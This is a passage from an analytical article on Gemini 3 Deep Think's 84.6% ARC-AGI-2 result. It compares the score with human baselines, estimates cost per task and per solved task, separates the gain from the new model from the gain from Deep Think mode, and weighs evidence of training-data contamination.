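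The 66% is a rough estimate, since the semi-private tasks may have had more or fewer testers than the typical candidate task. ARC Prize's average of 60% is the best figure available. The post leaves open which tasks that average covers, but ARC Prize stated under its launch table that the scores were for the semi-private set, with a few exceptions that don't include the 60% average.

Deep Think's 84.6% is far above all three estimates of the average person's score, but for some other systems it matters a lot which estimate is right. According to the post, GPT-5.2 and Poetiq's system had already passed the average person. If the true average is 60%, neither had, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the first ordinary model in the table above to do so. If it is 66%, Claude Opus 4.6 leads the average person by less than one standard error.

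### Why people didn't score higher

An average of around 60% is low for puzzles that ARC Prize describes as easy for humans. The LessWrong post considers several explanations, which have different implications for interpreting Deep Think's score.

Some of the tasks may simply be hard. By the post's count, the chart includes over 300 candidates that fewer than two people solved, so the designers often misjudged what people would find easy. The selection rule removed those, but it would have let through others that were nearly as hard. If nine people try a task that only one person in nine can solve, there is about a 26% chance that two or more will succeed and the task will qualify. A high AI score on tasks like these is a real achievement, and a good system could far outperform the average person.

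Other tasks may be ambiguous, with several rules that fit the examples. ARC Prize acknowledged at the launch that certain tasks have "explicit ambiguity" and gave this as a reason for allowing two attempts. The post suggests that even an ideal solver would average only 50% on a task with two valid answers, or 33% on one with three. Those figures are correct for a single attempt. With two attempts, a solver who notices all the valid answers will always be right if there are two, and will be right two times in three if there are three. Ambiguity would therefore lower the scores of people who noticed only one reading much more than those of a careful solver.

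Deep Think's score also limits how common severely ambiguous tasks can be. If every task had three equally good answers and Deep Think couldn't tell which one the designers preferred, it could expect to score at most 67% with two attempts at each. But a model that had practised on many similar tasks might have learned the designers' preferences, so the score doesn't rule out a fair number of ambiguous tasks.

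The pay may also have encouraged people to give up early. Participants had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved task, so they could earn the most by skipping tasks that looked slow. Suppose a hard task would take another ten minutes, with an even chance of success. Continuing would earn an average of 25 cents a minute, while moving on to typical tasks, with a success rate of 62% and a median time of 2.3 minutes, would earn about $1.35 a minute.

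The published times fit this explanation. The median was 2.3 minutes for all tries and 2.2 minutes for successful ones, so failed tries can't typically have lasted much longer than successful ones. People determined to solve a hard puzzle would have spent much longer. But some failures may have been quick wrong answers from people who thought they were right, and the medians don't distinguish these from tries that people gave up on.

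People did about as well on the first version under different conditions. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2025) collected attempts from more than 1,700 people on the 800 public tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The LessWrong post gives their average as 76% on the training tasks and 64% on the evaluation tasks. They were online workers paid $10 for trying five tasks, plus a $1 bonus if they had solved one picked at random. They had less money at stake per task than the people in San Diego but no similar reason to hurry. This makes it harder to blame the low ARC-AGI-2 average on weak motivation alone, though the ARC-AGI-1 tasks were also easier.

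*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes in a correction that ARC Prize has put its human testing data on Hugging Face. ARC Prize had promised at the launch to release data on the public tasks. The human average on the public evaluation tasks would be a good estimate for the semi-private ones, since the two sets are closely matched in difficulty. The totals in the paper (62%, 66% and 75%) mix accepted and rejected tasks, or training and evaluation tasks, so none of them is the right figure to compare with 84.6%.

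### What "above human level" can mean here

Each human score supports a different claim about Deep Think.

| Human score | What it measures | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, with estimates from about 50% to 66% | The average participant, in a timed session | Deep Think did much better than the average participant |
| 97% and 98%, on ARC-AGI-1 only | Two people who tried all the private tasks | Deep Think, at 96.0% on ARC-AGI-1, was about level with two capable people on the older puzzles |
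| 100% | Whether at least two people solved each task | People can solve some tasks that Deep Think failed |

Deep Think clearly outscored the average participant. Even if the true average is 66%, its lead is more than five times the standard error of its score. However, participants had a few minutes per puzzle and a reason to skip the hard ones, while Deep Think could work on each task at length.

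No published score supports the stronger claim that Deep Think was better than a capable person trying hard. Nobody is known to have attempted all 120 semi-private tasks without a time limit, which would take about ten hours at five minutes per task. ARC Prize could test this by paying a dozen people for each correct grid and publishing the spread of their scores.

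## What each task cost

ARC Prize's run of Deep Think on the 120 semi-private tasks cost about $1,634, or $13.62 per task. A run of Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $115, or $0.96 per task, and solved nine fewer tasks. ARC Prize has reported an efficiency figure alongside its scores since it launched ARC-AGI-2. It explained at the time that brute-force search could eventually solve the puzzles, so a score means little unless you know what it took to get it. It chose cost as the first efficiency measure because dollars are the easiest unit for comparing machines with people.

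Chollet's definition of intelligence measures efficiency by the experience a system needed to acquire a skill. Cost per task is a different measure that leaves out training, so a model might be cheap to run on these puzzles because it had practised on a million similar grids.

### From tokens to dollars

AI companies charge one price for the tokens a customer sends and a higher one for the tokens the model writes, which include its reasoning. The calculation is

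cost per task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / number of tasks

For example, Google charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens for a later model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). At those prices, a run of 120 tasks that used 1 million input tokens and 8 million output tokens would cost $1.50 + $60 = $61.50, or about 51 cents per task. Nearly all of that is for output, so a model that thinks for longer costs more even if its final answer is the same length. The total also includes the tasks the model gets wrong.

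ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* specifies that cost per task be calculated from public retail prices, not from what the provider spends on computing. Anyone can look up a retail price, and it's what a customer would pay. But a company can make its model look more efficient by cutting the price without changing the model. It could also sell at a loss, which the cost per task would not show.

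### A price for a model that had none

Deep Think had no public price per token in February 2026. The public could get it only through the Ultra subscription, which had cost $250 a month in December. That would pay for about 18 tasks at $13.62 each, but a monthly fee can't be converted into a price per token. ARC Prize therefore had to use either another model's price or one that Google supplied privately.

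Estimates of this kind can be far off. Chollet and colleagues give a cost of $20,000 per task for the most expensive setting of OpenAI's o3 preview. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* gives $3,400. It starts from $200 for the cheaper setting and assumes 172 times as much computation, which would give $34,400. A starting cost of $20 would give about $3,400, so that figure may be left over from an older estimate.

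In a footnote on its leaderboard, the ARC Prize Foundation calls a cost provisional and bases it on Gemini 3 Pro's prices. The footnote almost certainly refers to the November version of Deep Think. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), written when Gemini 3 came out, supports this by describing that version's cost on ARC-AGI-1 as unknown, but "presumably" $44.26 per task. Because the figure is exact to the cent, it probably came from a provisional entry on the leaderboard.

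The footnote was still on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* in March 2026, and it is on the current leaderboard too. It may apply only to the November entry, or to the February one as well. ARC Prize's promise to retest "once released" fits the February entry less well, because Google released the new version on the day the score came out.

If the February cost of $13.62 per task is also an estimate, it would be the same with either Pro model's price. Deep Think's gains came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google sold at the same price as Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. The estimate would be wrong only if Google charged a different rate for Deep Think itself. At twice the rate per token, for example, the same run would have cost $27.24 per task.

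If ARC Prize used the Pro price, Deep Think must have used roughly 14 times as many tokens per task as Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it cost 14 times as much.

### Cost per solved task

The average cost of a correct answer is the cost of a run divided by the number of tasks solved. The table lists this figure for the main systems available in February 2026, plus the November version of Deep Think and the winner of the 2025 competition.

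| System | Cost per task | Whole run | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February version | $13.62 | $1,634 | 101.5 | $16.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.96 | $115 | 92.5 | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $3.47 | $416 | 82.5 | about $5 |
| Poetiq's system on Gemini 3 Pro | about $30 | $3,600 | 65 | $55 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.90 | $228 | 63.5 | $3.59 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, November version | about $77 | $9,240 | 54 | $171 |
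| NVARC, 2025 competition winner | $0.20 | $24 | 29 | $0.83 |

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* gives the cost for GPT-5.2, and Longterm Wiki's copy of ARC Prize's December 2025 results post gives the cost for Poetiq. The cost for Claude Opus 4.6 is approximate and might be for either High or Max effort. The model's scores at those two settings are nearly identical, so the cost per solved task is about $5 either way.

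NVARC's $0.20 per task is the least comparable figure in the table. The entry ran on the competition's own hardware, under a budget of $50 for 120 tasks, so the figure covers computing time without any company's profit margin. NVARC was also tested on the private set instead of the semi-private one.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was cheaper and more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Deep Think outscored Poetiq's system at less than half the cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think were therefore the two sensible choices among the table's commercial systems for puzzles like these by the end of February.

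The average price of a correct answer favours systems that solve only the easy tasks. NVARC has the lowest figure in the table, at 83 cents, but it failed about three quarters of its tasks, so a buyer could not have got correct answers to most of the tasks from it at that price.

### What nine more tasks cost

Deep Think solved nine more tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its run cost $1,519 more. Each additional solved task therefore cost about $169, more than ten times Deep Think's average of $16.10. This marginal cost is the better figure for someone who already has the cheaper model and is deciding whether to pay for Deep Think.

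The marginal cost is also very uncertain, because the nine-task lead is partly luck. It would have been $506 with a lead of three tasks and $101 with a lead of fifteen. Both leads are within about one standard error of the published one, if the two scores are treated as independent.

Until Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, the strongest alternative was Claude Opus 4.6. Deep Think solved about 19 more tasks than Opus 4.6 for about $1,218 more, or roughly $64 per extra task. Deep Think did not change that week, but its marginal cost rose to $169 per extra task because Google had released a better cheap model.

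A customer could also run Gemini 3.1 Pro first and send only the tasks it fails to Deep Think. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the equivalent of 27.5 tasks, which would cost about $375 at Deep Think's average rate. Using both models would cost about $490 in total, instead of $1,634 for Deep Think alone, and would solve at least as many tasks. Each task solved beyond Gemini 3.1 Pro's own total would cost $42 or less on average.

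It is hard to know which tasks to send on to Deep Think. On ARC-AGI-2, a model can test a proposed rule on the example pairs, but a wrong rule may fit all of them. The plan would work better for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as programming problems that come with thorough tests. The tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed are also probably harder than average, so Deep Think might run longer on them and cost more than $13.62 per task.

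### Cheaper than the November version

The November version of Deep Think cost about $77 per task, or about $9,240 for the whole run, not far below ARC Prize's $10,000 limit. By February the cost per task had fallen by about 82%, while the number of tasks solved had risen from 54 to 101.5, so the cost per solved task had fallen by about 91%.

The $77 figure is provisional, but it is consistent with other known costs. The *Addendum* gives a presumed cost of $44.26 per task for the same system on ARC-AGI-1, so ARC-AGI-2 tasks cost about 1.7 times as much. The gap is similar for other models. For example, a DeepSeek model that ARC Prize tested in July 2026 cost about twice as much per task on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1.

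If ARC Prize used Gemini 3 Pro's prices for both runs, the whole saving came from Deep Think using about 5.7 times fewer tokens. If it used a different price in February, some of the saving could come from the price, but the February price per token would have to be about 5.7 times too low to cancel the saving completely.

Deep Think also became less expensive relative to the ordinary model. On ARC-AGI-1 in November, Gemini 3 Pro cost $0.493 per task according to the *Addendum*, so Deep Think cost about 90 times as much. On ARC-AGI-2 in February, Deep Think cost 14 times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference in benchmark versions is unlikely to explain such a large change. More likely, Google had found a way to gain more from much less extra thinking.

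### What ARC Prize paid people

Data Phoenix reported that ARC Prize lists a human cost of $17 per task, based on what ARC Prize paid the people who tried the puzzles in San Diego. Deep Think's $13.62 is slightly lower than this figure. Most of the participants' pay was a flat fee for turning up, so the human cost depends mainly on how one treats that fee.

Based on the study's totals, show-up fees of $115 to $150 for each of the 515 sessions came to between $59,000 and $77,000. If each of the 8,277 successes counted as a solved task, people would have earned about $41,000 more, at $5 per task.

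| What the figure includes | Human cost |
|---|---|
| Solving time only, at an assumed wage of $20 an hour | About $1.25 per success |
| The $5 reward only | $5 per success |
| All pay, divided by the number of successes | $12 to $14 per success |
| All pay, divided by the 1,417 candidate tasks | $71 to $84 per task |

The first row uses the typical 2.3 minutes per try from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* and the overall success rate of 62%. At the illustrative $20 wage, a person's correct answer costs the same as one from Gemini 3.1 Pro and about a thirteenth as much as one from Deep Think.

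The show-up fee paid for people's time and travel even if they solved nothing, so it was unrelated to the difficulty of the puzzles. If ARC Prize had kept people for three hours instead of 90 minutes for the same fee, the human cost per task would have dropped sharply without anyone getting better at the puzzles. LeGris and colleagues paid their online participants a base rate of only $2 per task tried.

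The last row of the table gives the cost that corresponds to the panel's 100% score. ARC Prize lists the same $17 cost for the panel and the average person, but the panel needed several people to try each task. Paying all of them cost $71 to $84 per candidate task, about five or six times Deep Think's price. That figure includes the candidates ARC Prize later rejected, since they could only be identified by testing them.

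*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that AI had already overtaken people on cost, because GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per task while participants earned $5 per task plus the fee. However, the $1.90 is for each task attempted, while the $5 is for each task solved. GPT-5.2 cost $3.59 per solved task, which is still less than $5 but more than a person would cost if paid $20 an hour for solving time alone. Deep Think cost $16.10 per solved task, which is more than people cost by every method in the table except the one that pays for a whole panel.

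### The same score six months later

On 13 August 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash also scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores but not costs. Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models, and this one has an ordinary public price, so the cost of its score can be roughly estimated.

Gemini 3.7 Flash costs $7.50 per million output tokens, so it would have to write about 1.8 million tokens per task to cost as much as Deep Think. That would take an hour and a half at the speed Artificial Analysis measured, about 340 tokens a second. On Artificial Analysis's own tests, which are different from ARC-AGI-2, the model averaged 1.7 minutes per task at high reasoning. Two attempts of that length would cost about 52 cents. If the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles took ten minutes per attempt, two attempts would cost about $3.

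The true cost per task was therefore probably between 50 cents and $3, so the price of an 84.6% score fell by between 78% and 96% in six months. The estimate assumes one test input per task and ignores the cost of input tokens, but correcting for both would raise it only modestly.

Exact costs are available for scores below Deep Think's 84.6%. In December 2025, the best system ARC Prize had verified was Poetiq's, which scored 54% at about $30 per task. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 61.4% at $0.04 per task, about 1/750 of Poetiq's cost, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. All 120 tasks together cost about $5, the amount ARC Prize had paid a person for solving one task.

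## Why the score nearly doubled in three months

Google replaced Deep Think's underlying model between November and February, and the new model probably accounts for nearly all of the rise from 45.1% to 84.6%. A week after the Deep Think result, Google released that model separately as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it scored 77.1% in its ordinary mode. The February run also cost far less than the November one, so the rise probably didn't come from letting Deep Think reason for longer.

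### What Google has disclosed about Deep Think

An ordinary reasoning model writes one chain of thought and then answers, while Deep Think works on several chains at once. The fullest public description, Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025), covers an earlier version built on Gemini 2.5. That version generates many ideas in parallel and may revise or combine them before it answers. It also gets more time to think, which Google trained it to use through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Jack Rae of Google DeepMind said that the parallel chains can "integrate with each other", according to TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025), so the model apparently does more than choose the most common answer among them.

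Versions of Deep Think use very different amounts of computation. One version reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but took hours on hard problems. The version Google put in its app that August was much faster but reached only bronze level. For research problems, Woodruff, Cohen-Addad, Jain and colleagues added a long series of verification steps after the parallel stage (*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, 2026). Google hasn't said whether the version ARC Prize tested did anything similar.

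Gemini 3 Pro, the ordinary model, probably now gets some of the training that was once special to Deep Think. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes extra reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Gemini 3 Pro's training in almost the same words.

Google has not disclosed the reinforcement learning algorithm, the number of parallel chains, how they share results or how the system picks a final answer. It has not published token counts for either ARC-AGI-2 run. The methods note for the February release, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), does not name the underlying model.

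The cost gives a rough idea of the number of chains. Both Pro models cost $12 per million output tokens, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. At that rate, the November version's $77 per task would pay for about 6.4 million tokens, or 2.5 million per attempt. A single chain could hardly have been that long, because Gemini 3 Pro can take in at most 1 million tokens and write at most 64,000 in one reply. Each attempt would need about 40 replies of the maximum length. The same calculation for February gives about 440,000 tokens per attempt, or seven such replies. Both estimates assume that ARC Prize priced Deep Think's tokens at the Pro rate, and Deep Think may have a higher reply limit.

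### How longer reasoning helps on a puzzle

An ARC task includes the correct outputs for its examples, so a solver can test a rule before relying on it. In the invented puzzle with the red and green corners, a model might first propose that the bottom row turns blue. The second example rules this out, so the model tries a rule based on the corner colour. This rule fits both examples, and the model then applies it to the test input. A model that answered at once would have to find the right rule on its first try.

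Chollet and colleagues call this process a refinement loop, and they found signs of it in the reasoning of other companies' models. In one excerpt, Claude Opus 4.5 detected that its solution broke one of the puzzle's conditions and tried other arrangements. In another, it checked a single cell by row and column.

Parallel chains give the model more chances to find the right rule. If each chain has a 30% chance of finding it, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten independent chains will. Checking the proposed rules against the examples then eliminates most of the wrong ones.

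Chains from the same model aren't independent. If a model never generates the idea that the holes in a rectangle might stand for a colour, ten chains will fail just as one would. The November scores suggest that this happened a lot. Gemini 3 Pro solved 31.1% of the tasks. With a 31.1% chance on every task, three independent tries with perfect checking would have solved 67%. Deep Think solved only 45.1%, at about 95 times Gemini 3 Pro's cost per task. For most of the tasks that Gemini 3 Pro failed, even with a great deal of extra thinking, either the right rule never came up or the system couldn't identify it.

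### 96 tokens against 138,000

Chollet and colleagues reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 reasoning tokens, while the November version of Deep Think used 138,000 on the same task. They use the comparison to show that higher reasoning modes use many more tokens even when a task doesn't require them.

This puzzle's ratio of over 1,400 to 1 is not typical. The cost ratio across all of ARC-AGI-1 was about 90 to 1. Gemini 3 Pro's average cost on that benchmark would have paid for about 41,000 tokens per task, so this puzzle must have been exceptionally easy for it.

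The example suggests one way Google could have made Deep Think cheaper by February. A system that stopped early on easy puzzles would save a lot of tokens and lose few points, if any. Google hasn't said whether it did this.

### More thinking, better-organised thinking or a better model

If the rise had come from more computation alone, the February run should have cost more than the November run, not 82% less.

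Google may also have organised the computation better. Poetiq's refinement system had already done this with the same underlying model, beating the November version of Deep Think by 9 points at 40% of the cost. ARC Prize (2025) predicted that AI companies would build general improvements of this kind into their own services.

When the February result came out, some observers assumed that Google had kept Gemini 3 Pro and improved the software around it. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls believing this. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that anyone willing to build a system that used even more computation could already get capabilities far beyond Deep Think's. It was reasonable to assume that Google had changed only the software until a week later, when Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Deep Think, 23 points above Poetiq's result with the older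 model.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved two and a half times as many tasks as Gemini 3 Pro without thinking much longer. Its run cost $0.96 per task, compared with $0.81 for Gemini 3 Pro, at the same price per token, so it used roughly a fifth more tokens. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports a similar pattern on a broader set of tests by Artificial Analysis, where the new model scored higher with about the same number of tokens, and concludes that the gains seem to come from a better model.

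It is unclear how Google improved the model. In its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind says the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the older card for the architecture and training data. Both models have a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, so Google probably kept the original training on web text and added to the training that follows it, such as reinforcement learning. That later training may have included grid puzzles, which would also make the model look better on ARC-AGI-2.

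### Splitting the rise into model and mode

Four verified scores make it possible to estimate how much came from the model and how much from Deep Think.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gain from the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mode | 31.1% | 77.1% | 46.0 points |
| Deep Think | 45.1% | 84.6% | 39.5 points |
| **Gain from Deep Think** | 14.0 points | 7.5 points | |

To get from the November score to the February one, subtract what Deep Think added to the old model, switch models, and add what Deep Think contributed to the new one:

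45.1 − 14.0 + 46.0 + 7.5 = 84.6

On this accounting, the new model contributed 46 points and the change in Deep Think's contribution took away 6.5.

Deep Think added 14.0 points in November and only 7.5 in February, but that doesn't mean it got worse, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had left it less room to improve. It gained 33% of the 22.9 points available in February, compared with 20% of the 68.9 available in November. Luck could also explain the change. If the scores are independent, the standard errors of the two gains are 6.2 points for November and 5.1 for February. The 6.5-point difference between the gains then has a standard error of 8.0, which is larger than the difference itself. The 46-point gain from the new model is about eight times its standard error.

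The November version of Deep Think could run code, according to Hassabis and colleagues, but Google's listing for Gemini 3 Pro mentions no tools. If Gemini 3 Pro ran without them, some of Deep Think's 14.0-point lead may have come from running code rather than from parallel thinking.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, the change of model again mattered more than Deep Think mode, this time by a factor of about two. Without tools, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 44.4%, while Deep Think scored 41.0% in November and 48.4% in February. The new model added 6.9 points in ordinary mode and 7.4 in Deep Think, and Deep Think added 3.5 points to the old model and 4.0 to the new one. Both effects were small next to the 46-point jump on ARC-AGI-2.

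On other tests, Deep Think added little or nothing. It scored 81.5% on MMMU-Pro, which tests understanding of images and text together, against 80.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in ordinary mode. In Google's cybersecurity tests, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for its cost, and it showed no higher capability even with a lot of computation.

### Whether the February version ran on the new model

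The decomposition assumes that the February version of Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google didn't mention this in its announcement on 12 February, when Gemini 3.1 Pro was unreleased and the product was called Gemini 3 Deep Think. A week later, Google DeepMind introduced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the "upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible", referring to the Deep Think update. Its product page describes Deep Think as built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and lists the 84.6% under "Gemini 3.1 Deep Think Feb 2026".

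If Deep Think was still running on Gemini 3 Pro in February, the mode must have added 53.5 points to that model's score. In November it had added 14, using several times as many tokens.

A smaller doubt, but one harder to rule out, is that Google may have given the model inside Deep Think extra training, as it did with Gemini 2.5, or used a slightly different version from the one it released a week later. If so, the 7.5 points include the effect of that difference as well as that of parallel thinking.

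### Tests that would separate the causes

Measuring the effect of computation requires running the same model with different amounts of it. ARC Prize does this for models with adjustable reasoning and connects each model's results with a line on its leaderboard. These lines typically flatten as thinking time increases, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on an earlier generation, includes similar curves for mathematics, programming and science questions.

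Google has also published such curves for Deep Think, but only for mathematics. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026), published the day before the February release, compares the July 2025 and January 2026 versions on Olympiad-level proofs. Both did better with more computation, and the newer version scored higher at equal computation, reaching about 90%. More computation therefore can't explain the whole improvement in mathematics either. But the two versions may differ in both the model and the way Deep Think uses it, so the curves don't separate those causes.

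The same article has some evidence that the way the work is organised matters. Google built a research agent called Aletheia on top of Deep Think, with a separate step that checks a proposed proof for flaws. If it finds any, the agent revises the proof or starts again. On PhD-level exercises, Aletheia scored about 46%, while Deep Think alone reached about 38% at best and used more computation.

The cleanest test on ARC-AGI-2 would be to run the November version of Deep Think's method on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the February version on Gemini 3 Pro, with the same token budget for each. Only Google could do that. Outside researchers could do a cheaper test by running Gemini 3.1 Pro about 14 times on each of the 120 public tasks and submitting the two most common answers. At $0.96 per run, this would cost about $13.44 per task, close to Deep Think's $13.62, and about $1,600 in total. If the result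 matched Deep Think's score on the same tasks, Deep Think's advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro could be due entirely to the amount of computation. If it fell well short, the way Deep Think combines and checks its chains of reasoning would explain some of the advantage.

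## Whether the model already knew this kind of puzzle

Deep Think's underlying model was almost certainly trained on ARC puzzles before the February run. ARC Prize publishes more than a thousand tasks for anyone to learn from, so that alone doesn't discredit the 84.6%. How far to discount the score depends on which puzzles the model was trained on, and Google hasn't disclosed that.

### Three kinds of contamination

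Contamination means that a model's training included test material, or something very close to it. On ARC-AGI-2 it could take three forms.

A leak of the semi-private tasks themselves would be the most damaging form of prior exposure. A system that can solve 60% of new tasks would score 80% if it had memorised the answers to half of the semi-private set. ARC Prize's data-retention terms are meant to prevent such a leak.

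ARC Prize allows training on the public tasks and provides 1,000 training tasks for that purpose. A model that has also trained on the 120 public evaluation tasks will score higher on them than its ability warrants. Its semi-private score should rise much less, because the semi-private tasks have different rules.

A company could also generate huge numbers of puzzles in the same style and train on them, which breaks no rule either. Public and semi-private scores would both rise, and the model really would be better at new ARC-style puzzles. The score would mislead only people who took it as a sign of how well the model handles unfamiliar kinds of problems.

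| What the model trained on | Public score | Semi-private score | New tasks in the same style | New tasks in another style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked semi-private tasks | Little change | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| Public tasks | Rises most | Rises a little | Rises a little | Little change |
| Masses of generated puzzles | Rises | Rises | Rises | Depends on how well the practice carries over |

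### Green for 3, magenta for 6

The best-known evidence of familiarity is a line of Deep Think's reasoning from the Gemini 3 verification in late 2025, which ARC Prize quoted in its review of that year's competition: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC Prize's prompt gave the puzzle as plain digits and mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, but the line matches ARC's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

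A lucky guess is unlikely, because matching ARC's ten colours to the digits at random would get both right only about once in 90 tries. Nor could Deep Think have borrowed the code from another system that numbers colours. In the standard text-terminal codes, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan, and on electrical resistors they are orange and blue. The model must have recognised the puzzle format from the arrangement of the digits and remembered its colours.

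Knowing the colour code doesn't require any knowledge of the hidden tasks. The code appears in public software for viewing the puzzles and in many articles about them. Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cutoff was January 2025, two months before ARC-AGI-2 came out, so the model could have learned the code from ARC-AGI-1 material alone. Knowing that 3 is green also doesn't help much with finding a puzzle's rule.

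The line also comes from the November version of Deep Think, which scored 45.1%. That version had learned the format well enough to name the colours but still failed more than half the tasks. So recognising the format wasn't enough for a high score, and the line can't explain why the February version did so much better. The February model was based on Gemini 3 Pro and had presumably kept this knowledge, but ARC Prize's three accounts of the problem all quote the same excerpt, and none includes a trace from the 84.6% run.

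### How generated puzzles could beat a hidden test

ARC Prize's larger worry is about practice. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could prepare a model for puzzles it has never seen:

1. A model invents new grid puzzles and solves them.
2. Software checks the solutions.
3. The company trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. The improved model repeats the process, until it has worked through millions of puzzles.

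By then, almost any hidden task will resemble something the model has practised, if the hidden tasks come from the same distribution as the public ones. The model has little left to work out during the test, so the test no longer measures how well it adapts. ARC Prize believes this has happened with leading models on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

Making the puzzles is the easy part, because a program that picks a rule and applies it to random grids also produces the correct answers. Two public collections, RE-ARC and ARC-GEN, already do this for the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. However, they make new grids for old rules, and even that can go wrong. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), a study of whether models can use a puzzle's rule in several ways, gives an example. In one ARC task, each row of a three-by-three grid has one grey cell, and its position determines the row's colour.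 The RE-ARC program makes wider grids and divides each row into three regions. This fits the original examples, but nobody would infer it from them. Such puzzles pass an automatic check but are poor practice for the ones that people design.

A large company could afford a million attempts. At Gemini 3 Pro's retail cost of $0.81 per ARC-AGI-2 task, they would cost about $810,000, and Google doesn't pay retail prices for its own models.

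It is less certain that millions of puzzles would cover the hidden tasks. Suppose every rule were a sequence of steps chosen from 100 basic ideas. There would be a million possible three-step rules, so a million well-chosen puzzles could cover them all, but a million puzzles could cover only 1% of the four-step rules. Real rules don't break down so neatly, but the example shows why ARC-AGI-2 should be harder to cover by practice than ARC-AGI-1, since its tasks combine more ideas.

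Research on smaller models suggests that this kind of practice carries over poorly to other puzzles. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports more than 1,000 controlled training runs with three families of small models. Many models did well on puzzles like those they had trained on, but this only weakly predicted how well they did on others, and accuracy fell sharply on another benchmark. More training, or training on more kinds of puzzle, raised average accuracy, but the models still found some kinds hard.

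NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles to reach 24%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the benchmark. But its model had only 4 billion parameters, and a much larger one may learn more general lessons from the same puzzles. Practice on synthetic puzzles probably couldn't get a weak model to a score like 84.6%, but it could still add a lot to a strong model's score.

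ARC Prize's case is weakest on whether any company actually trained a model on millions of practice puzzles. Its only direct evidence is the colour line, which shows familiarity with the format but not training on that scale. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine whether the overfitting is accidental or deliberate, or measure how much it helps.

There is some circumstantial evidence that the model had trained on this kind of puzzle. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, and Beger and colleagues think other leading models probably did too. Google's ordinary model gained 46 points on ARC-AGI-2 between November and February but only about 7 on Humanity's Last Exam. Targeted practice would produce this pattern, but so could a general improvement in step-by-step reasoning, since Humanity's Last Exam also depends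 on knowledge. Anthropic's best ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 37.6% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 68.8% with Opus 4.6 at about the same time. These gains probably came partly from several companies training on grid puzzles and partly from the whole field getting better at this sort of reasoning.

### Does practice count against the score?

In October 2024, ARC Prize wrote that every task was unique and that there was no easy way to "cram" for the benchmark. The January 2026 report that warns of overfitting still describes ARC-AGI as a test nobody should be able to prepare for, because each task follows its own logic.

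These positions conflict less than they seem to. A model can practise the ideas that make up the rules of such puzzles, and the routine of proposing a rule and checking it, even though it can't practise the rule of a particular hidden task without seeing it. The model still has to find the right combination of ideas from about three examples, which Deep Think usually failed to do in November.

People also get better at problems by practising them. A student who has worked through every past exam paper still has to solve the new one, and most teachers would give full credit for correct answers. On this view, a model that can solve new ARC puzzles after training on a million others has learned something real.

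Chollet would answer that his definition of intelligence accounts for the practice behind a skill, so a million practice puzzles would count heavily against the model. The people ARC Prize tested in San Diego had only a short tutorial on the interface before starting. They also had a lifetime of looking at objects and shapes, but the benchmark is designed for solvers who already have this Core Knowledge.

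Even if the objection is right, someone who wants to know how Deep Think would do on another 120 puzzles from the same designers can take 84.6% more or less at face value, as long as the test tasks didn't leak. The objection matters a great deal, though, to anyone using the score to judge how quickly the model would learn an unfamiliar kind of problem.

### Comparing public and semi-private scores

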